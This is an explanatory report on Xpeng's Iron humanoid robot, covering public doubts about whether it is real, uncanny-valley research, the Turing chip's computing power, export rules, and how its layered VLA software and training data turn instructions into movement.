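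Some people still weren't persuaded. According to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* (2025), a new theory held that a person with a prosthetic leg was inside the suit. One reader of New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* complained that nobody had taken the fabric off the head. The open leg proves only that the leg is mechanical, but the video also showed the inside of the trunk, and the InsideEVs reporter, who saw Iron in person, judged it to be real, at least in its ability to walk. This evidence rules out a costume, but the reporter couldn't tell whether Xpeng's AI model was running during the walk, so it remains unclear how much the robot did on its own.

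It was also excellent publicity. Xpeng's Hong Kong shares closed nearly 9% higher on the Thursday, after the video but before the cutting that evening. Investors were also reacting to a new driving model and plans for robotaxis, so the robot alone doesn't explain the rise.

### "Ominous" and *Westworld*

The word "ominous" comes from a headline of 27 November 2026 on the technology site TechRadar, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026). The headline attributes a forecast about robots in homes to Xpeng's co-president but gives no source for "ominous". The quotation marks may indicate someone's actual words, or they may only distance the writer from a loaded term. The headline therefore doesn't establish that anyone in Guangzhou called Iron ominous, and it is poor evidence of how the public there felt.

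Poultney's line "We can see where those Westworld comparisons come from" refers to comparisons that go back at least to November 2025. *Westworld* is an HBO series about a theme park full of androids that visitors can't tell from people. An article in New Atlas made the comparison because Xpeng planned to use Iron as a tour guide, which made a park staffed by Irons easy to imagine. Timothy Beck Werth made it in Mashable because Iron's white webbing closely resembled the robots in the series. Both writers were describing the curvier 2025 version.

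Much of the other English-language coverage that month was also uneasy. SlashGear ran the headline *XPENG's Humanoid Robot Seems Like It's Straight Out Of A Dystopian Sci-Fi Film*, and Tangermann's *Robotics Company Explains Why Its Terminator-Style Robot Features Prominent Bazongas* included the line "These things are mega creepy". Beck Werth called the human body "a terrible blueprint for robots" and noted that creepy robots reliably make headlines. News outlets can benefit from that attention as well as Xpeng.

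Other humanoids get this reaction too. Brown (2026), in *I'm a 25-year-old founder who loves robots*, found most of today's humanoids creepy and "aggressively masculine". Brown runs a competing company, Andromeda Robotics, and so has an interest in saying so. People also called the 2025 Iron creepy, although it looked feminine, which suggests that changing the robot's apparent sex doesn't solve the problem.

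Chinese coverage put more weight on whether the robot was real and what it meant for the country. 环球网 (2025), a Chinese news site, relayed He Xiaopeng's complaint that people might have applauded the same technology had it come from abroad. He compared the doubts with those that Chinese electric cars faced ten years earlier. His complaint is only partly fair, because viewers remembered the best-known robot costume, which was American. At the 2026 motor show, a post from the car site 懂车帝 described foreign visitors crowding round Iron and high-fiving it, and asked whether the robot could open up a new market. These visitors had chosen to attend the show and approach the robot, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how shoppers in general would react.

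### The uncanny valley

Writers who find Iron creepy often mention the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in a 1970 essay. Mori suggested that people warm to a machine as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human. Their liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect, which forms a valley on a graph of liking against likeness. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real but feels cold and limp when shaken. Iron's soft covering and warmed palms address that complaint, whether or not Xpeng had the essay in mind. Mori also thought that movement would deepen the valley, and he advised designers to aim for a moderate likeness.

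Mori offered the idea without experiments, and later tests have given mixed results. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2021), screened 468 studies and combined 247 results from the 72 that met their criteria. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is essentially:

g = difference between the average ratings of two groups ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

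The average effect was large, at 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an ordinary figure beats one of an uncanny figure about 76% of the time. The effect was largest in studies that distorted faces (1.46) and smaller in those that blended one image gradually into another (0.94).

Other research found less support for the uncanny valley. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (2015), by Kätsyri and colleagues, found no consistent support for the claims that near-human likeness repels people or that movement makes the effect worse. It did find good support for a narrower idea, that people dislike a mismatch between human and artificial features, such as realistic skin with oversized eyes. *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (2009), co-written by Bartneck, the sceptic about factory humanoids, compared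 people's reactions to the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and to an android copy of him, and found that participants did not like the android any less.

These findings are compatible. Some humanlike figures do disturb people, as the meta-analysis shows, but human likeness alone doesn't seem to be the cause. This research is hard to apply to Iron because much of it uses faces, and Iron has a rounded display where a face would be. The 2025 version combined that display with a realistic body and a human walk, which is the sort of mismatch that Kätsyri and colleagues would expect to bother people. If they are right, the plainer 2026 body should make Iron less disturbing, but a more realistic face might not.

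A slightly eerie guide may do little harm in a shop, where customers meet it for a few minutes, can walk away, and may come in because it is strange. People would have to live with a household robot every day for years, including meeting it in a dark hallway at night, and a short experiment can't show whether unease fades or grows over that time. Oxford Economics suggests that future generations may find a robot in the pantry no more threatening than a toaster oven. That is possible, but it would not help Xpeng sell robots to people today.

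Xpeng could test He Xiaopeng's third argument directly, at least for showrooms. It could give some robots a humanlike exterior and others a plainly mechanical one, assign them to its stores at random, and compare how many customers approach and how long they stay.

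## What do the Turing chips do in Iron, and what do they share with cars and robotaxis?

Iron's three Turing chips run its AI models and control its body without a constant link to a data centre. DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026) reports that Xpeng designed the chip for driving and later put it in the robot. The chip is the clearest example of something Xpeng's cars and robots share.

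### What an AI processor does

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. To run one, a processor multiplies the input (the pixels of an image, for example) by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a language model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

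A neural processing unit has thousands of small multipliers that work in parallel. They reach the advertised TOPS only if all of them are constantly busy, but in practice many are idle until weights arrive from memory.

A demonstration from August 2026 gives an idea of the gap. Xpeng ran a complete general-purpose language model on one Turing chip at more than 20 tokens per second, according to 东方财富网's *小鹏在单颗图灵芯片上运行完整通用大模型 推理速度超20Tokens/秒* (2026). Suppose the model had 30 billion weights, the most that Xpeng says the chip can handle, and used all of them for every token:

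20 × 60 billion = 1.2 trillion operations per second

That is 0.16% of the 750 TOPS Xpeng gives for one chip. The gap is mostly due to memory, because the chip has to read every weight again for each new token. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 15 gigabytes, and reading it 20 times a second requires 300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Doubling that bandwidth could almost double how fast the robot produces speech, while doubling the TOPS would barely change it. For conversation, 20 tokens per second is plenty, since people speak only two or three words a second. However, if the model works through 200 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the customer waits ten seconds.

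When the chip processes an image, by contrast, it can apply each weight to many patches at once, so it reads memory less often and its peak speed matters more. Tesla's plans also suggest that memory can limit performance more than computing power does. The next version of its car computer, AI4.1, will have twice the memory and more bandwidth but only about 10% more computing power, according to IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026).

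Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each value. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory traffic and typically doubles the peak speed, but too few bits make the model's output worse. A TOPS figure therefore means little without the precision, which the reports on the Turing chip don't give.

Software can matter even more than hardware. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports that a conventional model with billions of parameters takes several seconds per run on Nvidia's Orin-X, which is far too slow for driving. Xpeng says it made the process up to 40 times faster on Orin hardware. A small vision network first condenses the images from seven cameras so that the main model has less to process. The software also uses lower precision where it can and merges steps to reduce memory access. The 40-fold figure is a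 best case, and some of the gain comes from doing less computation. Still, a gain close to that size on existing hardware would be a good reason not to rank robots by TOPS.

In 2025, He Xiaopeng argued that faster chips improve safety. Weaker chips may process only 3 to 10 camera frames per second, he said, and better ones 10 to 30, according to KrASIA's *Is Xpeng’s G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving*. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, Iron would move 40 cm between frames at 5 frames per second and about 7 cm at 30.

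### From first design to production cars

Xpeng began work on the Turing chip in 2020 and fixed the core design in 2022, after scrapping earlier versions. On 23 August 2024, it completed the tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. *XPENG completes tape-out of self-developed TURING chip* lists 40 cores, two neural processing units and two image processors, which prepare the camera images. The first car with the chip was the G7 Ultra, an SUV that Xpeng presented in June 2025. Series production cars have used the chip since the third quarter of that year.

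The best independent evidence about the chip is Yole Group's *Xpeng Turing Central ADAS SoC*. The market research firm took a chip from a G7 car and examined it under electron microscopes. It found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 7-nanometre process. The chip's general processor, graphics processor and neural processing unit share one memory, which saves copying data between them. The analysis doesn't establish how fast the chip runs Xpeng's models.

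TSMC has offered 7-nanometre production since 2018, so the process was already old when the Turing chip reached cars. Chips made on newer processes generally use less energy for the same calculation. Tesla's AI5 chip, due in volume in 2027, will use Samsung's 2-nanometre process and will go into the Optimus humanoid and Tesla's supercomputers before it goes into cars. Xpeng, by contrast, uses the same chip in its robot and its cars.

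By March 2026 Xpeng had shipped more than 200,000 Turing chips, and it aimed for nearly a million for the year, according to 凤凰网科技. At three chips per car, 200,000 are enough for about 67,000 cars. Brian Gu, Xpeng's president, told CNBC shortly before December that every car the company now sells uses the Turing chip instead of Nvidia's.

Xpeng's car owners haven't always had full use of the chips they paid for. In August 2026 Xpeng announced that it had switched on "the third chip" in its cars, for an assistant that can pull over or park on a spoken request. More than a year earlier, KrASIA had described the third chip in the G7 Ultra as the one for the cockpit, so it was probably doing much less than it could in the meantime. Iron's chips may also be underused at launch.

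### 2,250 or 3,000 TOPS?

The usual figure for Iron's three chips is 2,250 TOPS, or 750 each. Other figures per chip are similar. KrASIA reported about 700 before production began, and the figure for the G7 Ultra's three chips is "more than 2,200", or about 733 each. DIGITIMES equated one Turing chip with three Orin-X chips, which at 254 TOPS each would be 762.

The 3,000 TOPS in Xpeng's 2025 release is the total for four Turing chips, not three. Xpeng had already used the figure for the first Iron in April 2025, before the three-chip robot, in a release that AAP carried and that didn't give the number of chips. Xpeng may have planned four chips for the robot, then settled on three and left the old total in its publicity. It could also have copied the figure from its robotaxi, but that doesn't explain the April release, which came months before Xpeng announced the robotaxi's computer.

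Car makers sometimes advertise "effective" computing power, which has no standard definition. It may mean the peak speed multiplied by the share of it that real software can use, or a conversion into the equivalent number of a rival's chips. Xpeng claimed 20% better utilisation than most car chips, but that would only raise 2,250 to 2,700, so it doesn't explain the 3,000 either. The company has also claimed that the chip can reach "100%" utilisation, which is hard to take literally given the speed of Xpeng's own language model.

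| Machine | Date | Chips | Total TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Max (car) | June 2025 | 2 Nvidia Orin-X | about 508 |
| G7 Ultra (car) | June 2025 | 3 Turing | over 2,200 |
| Robotaxi | November 2025 | 4 Turing | 3,000 |
| Iron | November 2025 and November 2026 | 3 Turing | 2,250 |
| SUV in the 150,000-yuan class | July 2026 | 2 Turing (inferred) | 1,500 |
| "Max" cars with a single Turing chip | September 2026 | 1 Turing | 750 (calculated) |

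The least certain figure is the one for the cheaper SUV, which comes from a short social media post, *小鹏汽车推出15万级SUV，搭载1500TOPS算力* (囧鸽, 2026). Iron has as much computing power as Xpeng's most powerful 2025 car and three times as much as Xpeng's single-chip cars. In the G7 Ultra, two chips run the driving model and the third runs a model that interprets images and speech. Xpeng hasn't explained how Iron divides the work among its three chips.

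### The robotaxi

The robotaxi has a fourth chip probably because nobody is ready to take over the driving. Its hardware has two systems that back each other up, according to TechNode, so the four chips could form two pairs. If one pair failed, the other could still bring the car to a safe stop. The robotaxi also drives without laser scanners or high-definition maps, so the chips have to identify its surroundings mainly from camera images.

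Xpeng went from road tests with a person in the driver's seat to tests without one in eight months, and got its permit for demonstration services eleven months after announcing its robotaxi business, according to TechWeb. In November 2025 the company planned three robotaxi models for 2026, but the first purpose-built one is now due in 2027. Trials outside China should also start in 2027, with a wider rollout in two to three years, according to CNA's *China’s Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026).

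Robotaxis will be a hard test of the chip, which has to work for long hours in heat, cold and vibration. If it proves reliable there, that would be a reason to trust Iron's computer, but not its hands or balance.

### Why not use the cloud?

Xpeng calls its approach "strong edge, weak cloud". The edge is the robot, and the cloud is a data centre it reaches over a network. The company cites response time, privacy and running cost as its reasons.

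Balance is the most obvious task to keep on board. A standing robot resembles a weight on top of a pole, and if nothing corrects a small lean, it grows like this:

lean after time t = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(h ÷ g))

Here h is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), and cosh is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. With the weight at 90 cm, a lean of 1 degree grows to only about 1.05 degrees in a tenth of a second, a plausible network delay. After a full second it is almost 14 degrees, and the robot is falling. So losing the connection endangers a standing robot more than ordinary network delay does. The robot has less time to react when it is walking or catching a slipping cup.

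But balance control needs far less computing than a large AI model, so it doesn't justify three powerful chips. The chips are mainly there for vision and language, where the case for on-board computing is weaker. If a robot shop guide answers half a second late, the delay is a little awkward but not dangerous. A model on the robot also has to be small, because the chip's limit of 30 billion parameters is well below the size of the largest models in data centres. Operators can also upgrade data-centre hardware without modifying the robot.

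Putting the chips in the robot could raise or lower running costs. It avoids sending video to a data centre all day and paying for computing there. However, the robot's chips sit idle while the shop is closed, whereas a data centre can share each chip among many robots.

Privacy is a better argument for on-board chips, especially in homes. If Iron interprets its camera images on board, it doesn't need to transmit pictures of a customer's bedroom. But Xpeng could still collect the images, and it wants experience from working robots to improve its models. Buyers therefore need to know what data leaves the robot as well as where the computing happens.

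### Heat and battery life

The chips draw their power from the battery and turn all of it into heat. The AI Day figures don't include their power draw. If each chip used 50 watts (an invented figure), the three would draw 150 watts, more than a third of the 400 watts assumed earlier for the whole robot. They would use 225 watt-hours over the 1.5 hours of work that Xpeng promises between charges, which is 0.75 kg of battery at 300 Wh/kg.

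The same 150-watt load would be small in a car. Xpeng rates its X9 van at 16.2 kWh per 100 km, or about 8 kilowatts at an average of 50 km/h, and 150 watts is about 2% of that. A car also has plenty of space for cooling, while Iron's electronics sit inside a padded body covered with a skin.

He Xiaopeng suggested in 2025 that better compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for the chip, might eventually let one chip do the work of three. That would mainly save money in a car, but it would also let Iron work longer and produce less heat.

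### What do the cars and the robot share?

TechWeb sums up Xpeng's plan as one infrastructure for two kinds of product. The chip is the most solid part of that plan. The car and robot businesses also share training computers, data tools, engineers and some safety technology. For example, Iron has a version of the automatic emergency braking that protects pedestrians from cars. The two businesses can also buy common parts, such as chips, from the same suppliers.

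The AI models are only partly shared. A network that recognises people, edges and distances is useful in both cars and robots. But the vision system that Sia describes learns to focus on traffic lights, lane markings and other vehicles rather than the sky or empty road, which helps little when a robot is looking for the handle of a cup. The outputs differ even more, because a driving model controls steering and speed while a robot's model coordinates dozens of joints. Xpeng hasn't published how many weights, if any, the car and robot models share.

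The robot's joints, hands, balance and sense of touch have no counterpart in a car, so sharing technology with its cars helps Xpeng most with problems it had already largely solved.

### Does sharing make Iron cheaper?

Gu says that reusing chips, AI models and development tools helps Xpeng with costs and supply, according to 孙 (2026), in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*. This is almost certainly true of the chip, because designing one costs a lot however many Xpeng makes. If the design cost 2 billion yuan (again an invented figure) and Xpeng made a million chips, the design cost would be 2,000 yuan per chip, or 6,000 per robot. If Xpeng made the chip only for 10,000 robots, the design cost would be about 67,000 yuan per chip, or 200,000 per robot. A robot maker without a car business would have to buy its chips from another company.

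Savings on the chips have a limited effect on the cost of the whole robot. 虎嗅 estimates that hands and joint modules make up about 75% of a humanoid's hardware cost. The other 25% covers the battery, skeleton, sensors and skin as well as the chips, so Iron would still be expensive even if the chips were free.

凤凰网科技 reports that Gu also told CNBC the Turing chip has several times the computing power of the chips it replaced and a cost advantage over them, but the article gives no prices. Yole Group sells an estimate of the chip's production cost, which would be a good independent check on the cost claim.

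Xpeng may eventually separate its robot and car businesses. According to Humanoid.guide, He Xiaopeng said in an interview that all the external board members opposed buying a robot company three years earlier and now ask when the robotics unit might be spun out to raise money. A separate company could still buy Turing chips, but it would have to negotiate for the engineers and data tools it now gets from the car business.

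### Selling the chip to others

Gu told CNBC that Volkswagen already uses the Turing chip in cars for the Chinese market, and Yole Group also lists Volkswagen as a customer. This is a useful endorsement, since a large car maker would test a chip thoroughly before building cars around it. But Volkswagen bought about 5% of Xpeng, so it isn't a typical customer.

In October 2026 Xpeng set up a business, XPENG AI Engineering, to sell its chips, models and driving systems to other companies. TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026) presents sales to robot makers as a plan, while 孙 describes Gu as open to them. Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026) imagines a broader business, in which Xpeng earns money whenever a German firm sells a robot arm. Xpeng has reported enquiries so far, but these accounts don't name a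 robot maker that has ordered the chip. Rivals may hesitate to depend on a company that sells its own humanoid. If some do buy, Xpeng will spread the design cost over more chips, and its competitors will get the same computing power as Iron.

### Export rules

Chinese car makers turned to their own chips partly to depend less on American ones. Nvidia's Thor chip arrived late, and Xpeng and Nio dropped it from their plans, according to All About Industries' *Chip War in the Cockpit*. China's car industry association also advised caution in buying American chips.

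The Turing chip doesn't remove that dependence. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use American equipment and have to follow US export rules, as *Further Chip Restrictions on China* explains. US officials doubt that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can supply advanced chips in large volumes. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips for AI applications to Chinese customers. Press reports at the time put the limit at 7 nanometres, the process Yole Group later identified in the Turing chip. Xpeng said the order had no effect on its production, according to Reuters' *China's Xpeng says no impact from US curbs* (2024).

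Xpeng has since shipped the chip in large numbers, which supports its position. The order may not have covered processors for cars. That could matter for Iron, because it may be harder to argue that the chip is a car part once Xpeng sells it to robot makers as a general processor for physical AI. Because Xpeng's cars, robotaxis and Iron share the chip, all three would run short at the same time if TSMC had to stop deliveries, and the cars bring in most of Xpeng's revenue.

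## How does the software turn an instruction into movement?

Iron's chips run several programs at different speeds. The Turing Physical AI Architecture divides the work into three layers, System 2, System 1 and System 0. The first two names come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularised System 2 for slow, deliberate reasoning and System 1 for quick, intuitive thinking. Robot makers added System 0 for control that works more like a reflex.

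### One request, three layers

Suppose a salesperson tells Iron to "show this customer the car's boot". Xpeng says the robot takes tasks by voice or through an app and can keep a list of them. The middle column below gives Xpeng's account of each software layer, as TechWeb reports it. The right-hand column is hypothetical, because Xpeng hasn't published a record of Iron handling such a request.

| Layer | Xpeng's account | Illustration |
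|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the goal, reasons and plans the task | Identifies the car and the customer, then makes a plan: walk to the back of the car, ask the customer to stand clear, press the boot button, point out the space |
| System 1 | Chooses actions to suit the surroundings and the state of the body | Steers around a pram, then guides a finger to the button |
| System 0 | Controls the body in real time | Adjusts the motors so that the robot stays upright while its arm reaches out |

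Goals and actions pass down through the layers, and the body's state and the results of each action pass back up. This feedback matters most when something goes wrong. As a hypothetical example, if the finger misses the button, System 1 could try again slightly to the left. If the button works but the boot stays locked, System 2 would need a new plan, such as asking the salesperson for help.

Xpeng lists task planning, understanding of images and speech, navigation, manipulation, whole-body control and a separate monitor for safe movement among the parts of Iron's software, so its list has more parts than the three layers. The company used other names in 2025. Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) lists, alongside the VLA model, a "vision-language-thinking" model that probably did much of what System 2 does now.

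The published descriptions don't specify how System 2 passes a goal to System 1. It could send a short sentence, such as "press the button", or a list of numbers. Engineers can easily check a sentence, but it leaves out details like how hard to press. A list of numbers can carry more detail but is much harder for people to interpret.

### From pictures and words to movement

*TuringPAI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by Xpeng's own foundation model team, is the best public description of how the company builds VLA models. The team trained separate models for driving and for robot arms from a small base model with 0.65 billion parameters. The driving model is the compact version of VLA 2.0 that Xpeng plans to send to cars with Nvidia chips. The team didn't test the arm model on Iron, so the robot may use something larger or different.

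A VLA model first turns its inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *TuringPAI* produces one vector for each square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a camera image of 256 × 256 pixels gives 8 × 8 = 64 vectors. The model then condenses them to about 30% as many, roughly 19, which saves a lot of computing in the later stages. Each word or part of a word also has a vector, which the model learned in training. The third input is the robot's current position, which the arm model describes with 80 numbers. *TurboVLA* (2026), a research model from outside Xpeng, feeds such numbers directly to the part of the network that predicts movements.

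The network then combines the vectors through a process called attention. For the word "boot", it calculates how well each part of the image matches and converts the scores into shares:

share of one part = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all parts

If the boot, a door and the floor score 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 84%, 11% and 4%. The vector for the word "boot" therefore takes in mostly information about the boot in the image, including its position. The network repeats this many times with different scores.

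To produce a movement, *TuringPAI*'s arm model starts with random numbers and improves them in ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the change that the network predicts. This method, called flow matching, is useful when there is more than one good way to do something. For example, a robot can walk around a customer on the left or the right, but a network that averaged its training examples might steer it straight into the customer. Because flow matching starts from random numbers, it can produce a path on one side or the other.

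The software produces a chunk of six consecutive actions. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats the process. On one Nvidia Orin-X chip, the steps that Xpeng timed take 168 milliseconds in total, which allows at most six chunks, or about 36 actions, a second. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 8 cm in those 168 milliseconds. The robot could work out its next chunk while it carries out the current one, but it would then be acting on old images. *TuringPAI* leaves this problem to future work.

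Xpeng promotes VLA 2.0 as a model without a language step between vision and action, though the robot still needs language to understand the request. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) describes the path as "Vision–Implicit Token–Action". An implicit token is a vector that the model doesn't have to turn into a word, so the robot can steer right without the model first writing "there is a customer on the left". Skipping the text saves time, but it is less unusual than the publicity suggests. *TurboVLA* also turns images and an instruction into movements without writing any text.

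### Why can planning be slow when balance can't?

A plan to show a customer a boot stays valid for many seconds. If System 2 takes a second to make the plan, the customer waits a little while the lower layers keep the robot standing.

A slow planner can also use a larger model and remember more of what has happened. *TuringLLM* (2026), another paper from Xpeng's foundation model team, explains that reasoning and long records of images and actions improve decisions but take computing time that a machine in motion may not have. As a compromise, the team built a language model with 20 billion parameters that uses only about 2 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small "expert" networks, and the model picks about eight of them at a time. Such a model would suit System 2, although the paper presents it as a general foundation for cars and robots.

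Balance needs much faster corrections, but not because a robot falls quickly. As the earlier calculation showed, a lean of 1 degree barely grows in a tenth of a second. The forces under the feet change far faster. If a foot comes down at half a metre per second on a sole that pushes back with 50 newtons for each millimetre of compression (an invented but reasonable value), the force builds up like this:

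- **After 2 milliseconds:** 1 mm of compression, 50 newtons.
- **After 20 milliseconds:** 10 mm of compression, 500 newtons, which is most of Iron's weight.

A controller that makes 500 corrections a second can react ten times during those 20 milliseconds, while one that makes 50 can react only once. Late corrections can also make the robot sway, because it pushes against a lean that has already changed.

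The accounts of AI Day mention "different time scales" but give no rates for Iron. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, uses the same three labels and has published rates of 7 to 9 updates a second for System 2, 200 for System 1 and 1,000 for System 0. Iron's rates are probably roughly similar, because the same physics applies to both robots.

### How do such models learn?

A VLA model is usually trained first on pictures and text, which teach it what a boot looks like but little about distance. A caption can mention a car ahead without saying how far away it is or whether the gap is closing. *TuringPAI* therefore adds training exercises in estimating depth, size and position.

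Recordings of people are the cheapest examples for teaching a robot to move. In *IronMind*, a paper from Xpeng's robotics unit, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026) aim to scale up humanoid hand skills by pretraining on first-person recordings. Video from a head-mounted camera shows roughly what a robot's head camera would show during the same task, which makes it easier to use than video filmed from across the room. It doesn't record touch, however.

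Teleoperation gives more exact examples. An operator steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. The model then learns to produce the same commands from the same images. *IronMind* acknowledges three people for their help with teleoperation and data collection, so Xpeng uses remote control in its research. This is normal practice, and it doesn't mean an operator controls the robot in public demonstrations.

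An hour of recordings takes at least an hour of someone's work. Xpeng pretrained its arm model on about 500 hours of data from several types of robot. Recording that much would take one operator twelve and a half weeks at 40 hours a week, not counting failed attempts.

If the examples a robot imitates show only smooth successes, a small mistake puts it in a situation it has no example for. More hours of examples don't automatically fix this. Suppose a task takes 100 small decisions, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and it can't recover from a mistake. It then completes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). Operators can help by also recording how to recover from a bad grip.

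Robots can learn to balance and walk through reinforcement learning in simulation, as Iron did for its catwalk strut. The score might reward staying close to a recorded human movement and deduct points for wasted energy or a fall. Training then adjusts the weights of the robot's neural network so that high-scoring movements become more likely. Engineers also vary the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors so that the network doesn't depend on one exact set of simulated conditions.

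Simulation works better for the feet than for the hands because a hard floor is fairly easy to model, whereas fingers deform, objects slip and cloth folds in complicated ways. System 0 can therefore learn much of its job in simulation, but System 1 needs real recordings for the hands.

### The data facility and the faster training loop

Xpeng has built a robot data facility that covers more than 250 use cases and 15 types of job. According to TechWeb, real robots carry out tasks there to produce training data for contact, manipulation and whole-body control, which Xpeng's cars can't supply.

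The number of use cases doesn't show how much Iron has learned, because greeting a customer and plugging in a cable could each count as one. To judge the facility, an outsider would need to know the number of hours recorded, the share that includes touch, and how often the robot succeeds in places and with objects that were not in its training data.

The quality of the recordings matters as much as the quantity. In *TuringViT* (2026), Xpeng's research on image recognition, the team removed a fifth of its 25 million training images and captions for poor quality, and the average score on six tests rose from 74.4% to 76.8%. Better captions had already raised an earlier version's score from 49.4% to 60.7%. Robot recordings may benefit from similar cleaning, since many of them contain hesitations and clumsy grips.

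The claim that training now runs 10 to 12 times faster applies to version 6.4.0 of VLA 2.0, the driving model. Software agents now run that model's development cycle, and they can plausibly save a lot of time by choosing data, starting training runs and checking results day and night. However, Xpeng hasn't published the old and new training times or said whether both methods used the same number of processors. It is also unclear whether the faster cycle produces equally good models.

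A simple formula shows how demanding the claim is if it covers the whole cycle:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left at the old speed + share automated ÷ its speed-up)

A 10-fold gain would require the automated steps to have filled at least 90% of the old cycle, even if they now took no time. That could be true for a driving model, which engineers can train on stored recordings and test in simulation. But if physical tests take up half of the cycle for a robot hand, automating everything else can at most double the speed. The 10-to-12-fold gain is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how quickly Iron's hands will improve.

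### What can driving data teach a robot with hands?

A car and a robot both have to recognise people, judge distances, predict where someone will walk next and find a free path, so Xpeng's driving work gives Iron a head start on these tasks. Guiding visitors around a showroom is the robot task most like driving. At the November 2025 AI Day, an earlier Iron led a tour of Xpeng's headquarters, and Electrek reported that it navigated with the same neural networks as the cars.

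Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, describes the model behind VLA 2.0 as a bridge between cars and robots. *TuringPAI* reports, more precisely, that the driving and arm models start from the same weights, then train separately on very different amounts of data.

| | Driving model | Arm model |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | about 298,000 hours | about 500 hours |
| Camera views | 7 | 2 |
| Output | a path for the next 6 seconds, as 72 points | 6 consecutive actions |
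| Main test | recorded drives and Xpeng's own simulation | LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks |

Xpeng has almost 600 times as many hours of driving data as manipulation data, but the driving data can't simply substitute for the missing manipulation data. Manipulation requires touching objects, which good drivers avoid, so driving data contain no examples of how to hold an egg or how far a button moves before it clicks.

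A robot's hand also has to be more precise than a car. The driving model's predicted path for the next two seconds is off by an average of about 2 cm sideways and 15 cm lengthways. Part of that error only reflects drivers' choice of speed, and it hardly matters in traffic, but a finger that is 15 cm off misses the boot button. The shared base model's distance estimates in indoor photographs are off by 14.6% on average, or about 15 cm at one metre. That is far better than the 38% and 70% of the two models Xpeng compared it with, but a robot still has to correct its aim as its hand gets closer.

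The arm model completed 1,936 of 2,000 trials (96.8%) in its main test, LIBERO. It did best on tasks that vary the object (99.6%) and worst on the longest tasks (93.2%). LIBERO uses a simulated arm with a simple two-finger gripper, and Xpeng gave the model extra training on demonstrations from the same benchmark. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would control a 21-joint hand in a shop. The same success rate there would also mean about one failure in 31 attempts, which is too many for a robot that handles a customer's belongings.

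The test doesn't show that driving data helped, either, because Xpeng reports no comparison with an arm model trained without it. The larger π0.5 model from Physical Intelligence, an American company that doesn't make cars, scored almost the same (96.85%). Xpeng's model is clearly faster, taking 168 milliseconds for the timed steps compared with 422 for π0.5. This suggests that Xpeng has mainly learned from its car business how to make models small and fast, which is valuable in a robot that runs on a battery.

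Much of the shared knowledge comes from sources other than cars. Xpeng uses TuringViT, its image encoder, in its driving and cockpit systems and in the Iron programme, according to TechNode's *XPENG releases TuringViT for smart driving and humanoid robots* (2026). The encoder learned mainly from 850 million image-text pairs, many of them from public web collections. The language part of *TuringPAI* is a small version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Competitors without a car business can use the same public collections and language model.

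The evidence is better for transfer between humanoids with different bodies. Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *X-WBC*, trained one whole-body controller for several humanoids together in simulation. A shared part of the network learns how human movement unfolds over time, and a small part specific to each robot converts this into commands for its joints. They then used virtual-reality equipment to steer real robots with substantially different bodies through the same interface. Most earlier methods trained a separate controller for each robot, and *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) likewise notes that much of this research assumes a fixed body.

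Xpeng could benefit from this when it changes Iron's design, as it did when it reduced the robot's degrees of freedom from 82 to 76. It might keep most of what the older robot learned and retrain only the part that depends on the body. But the robots in this research all have roughly human shapes, so the results don't show that a model trained to drive a car can learn to use hands.

The software most lacks information about contact. *TuringPAI* lists richer data on contact and on the robot's own position as a goal for future work. Iron already has touch sensors, but Xpeng has to train the software to interpret their signals, which requires recordings from robots with the same kind of skin.

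### Skills and updates

Xpeng's planned platform for business partners will also offer ready-made, downloadable skills and a way to check new ones before the robot starts work. He Xiaopeng told staff in February 2026 that the company would open its software development kit to developers worldwide, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The steel company Baosteel was due to be an early partner.

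The word "skill" could cover very different amounts of work. These examples are illustrations, since Xpeng hasn't published a catalogue:

- **New knowledge:** a shop adds facts about its products, and the robot answers questions about them. This may take only an afternoon.
- **A new sequence:** the robot learns to greet a visitor, walk to the lift and return to the desk, using movements it already has.
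- **A new movement:** the robot learns to open an unfamiliar type of packaging. A partner would probably have to record demonstrations and retrain part of System 1.

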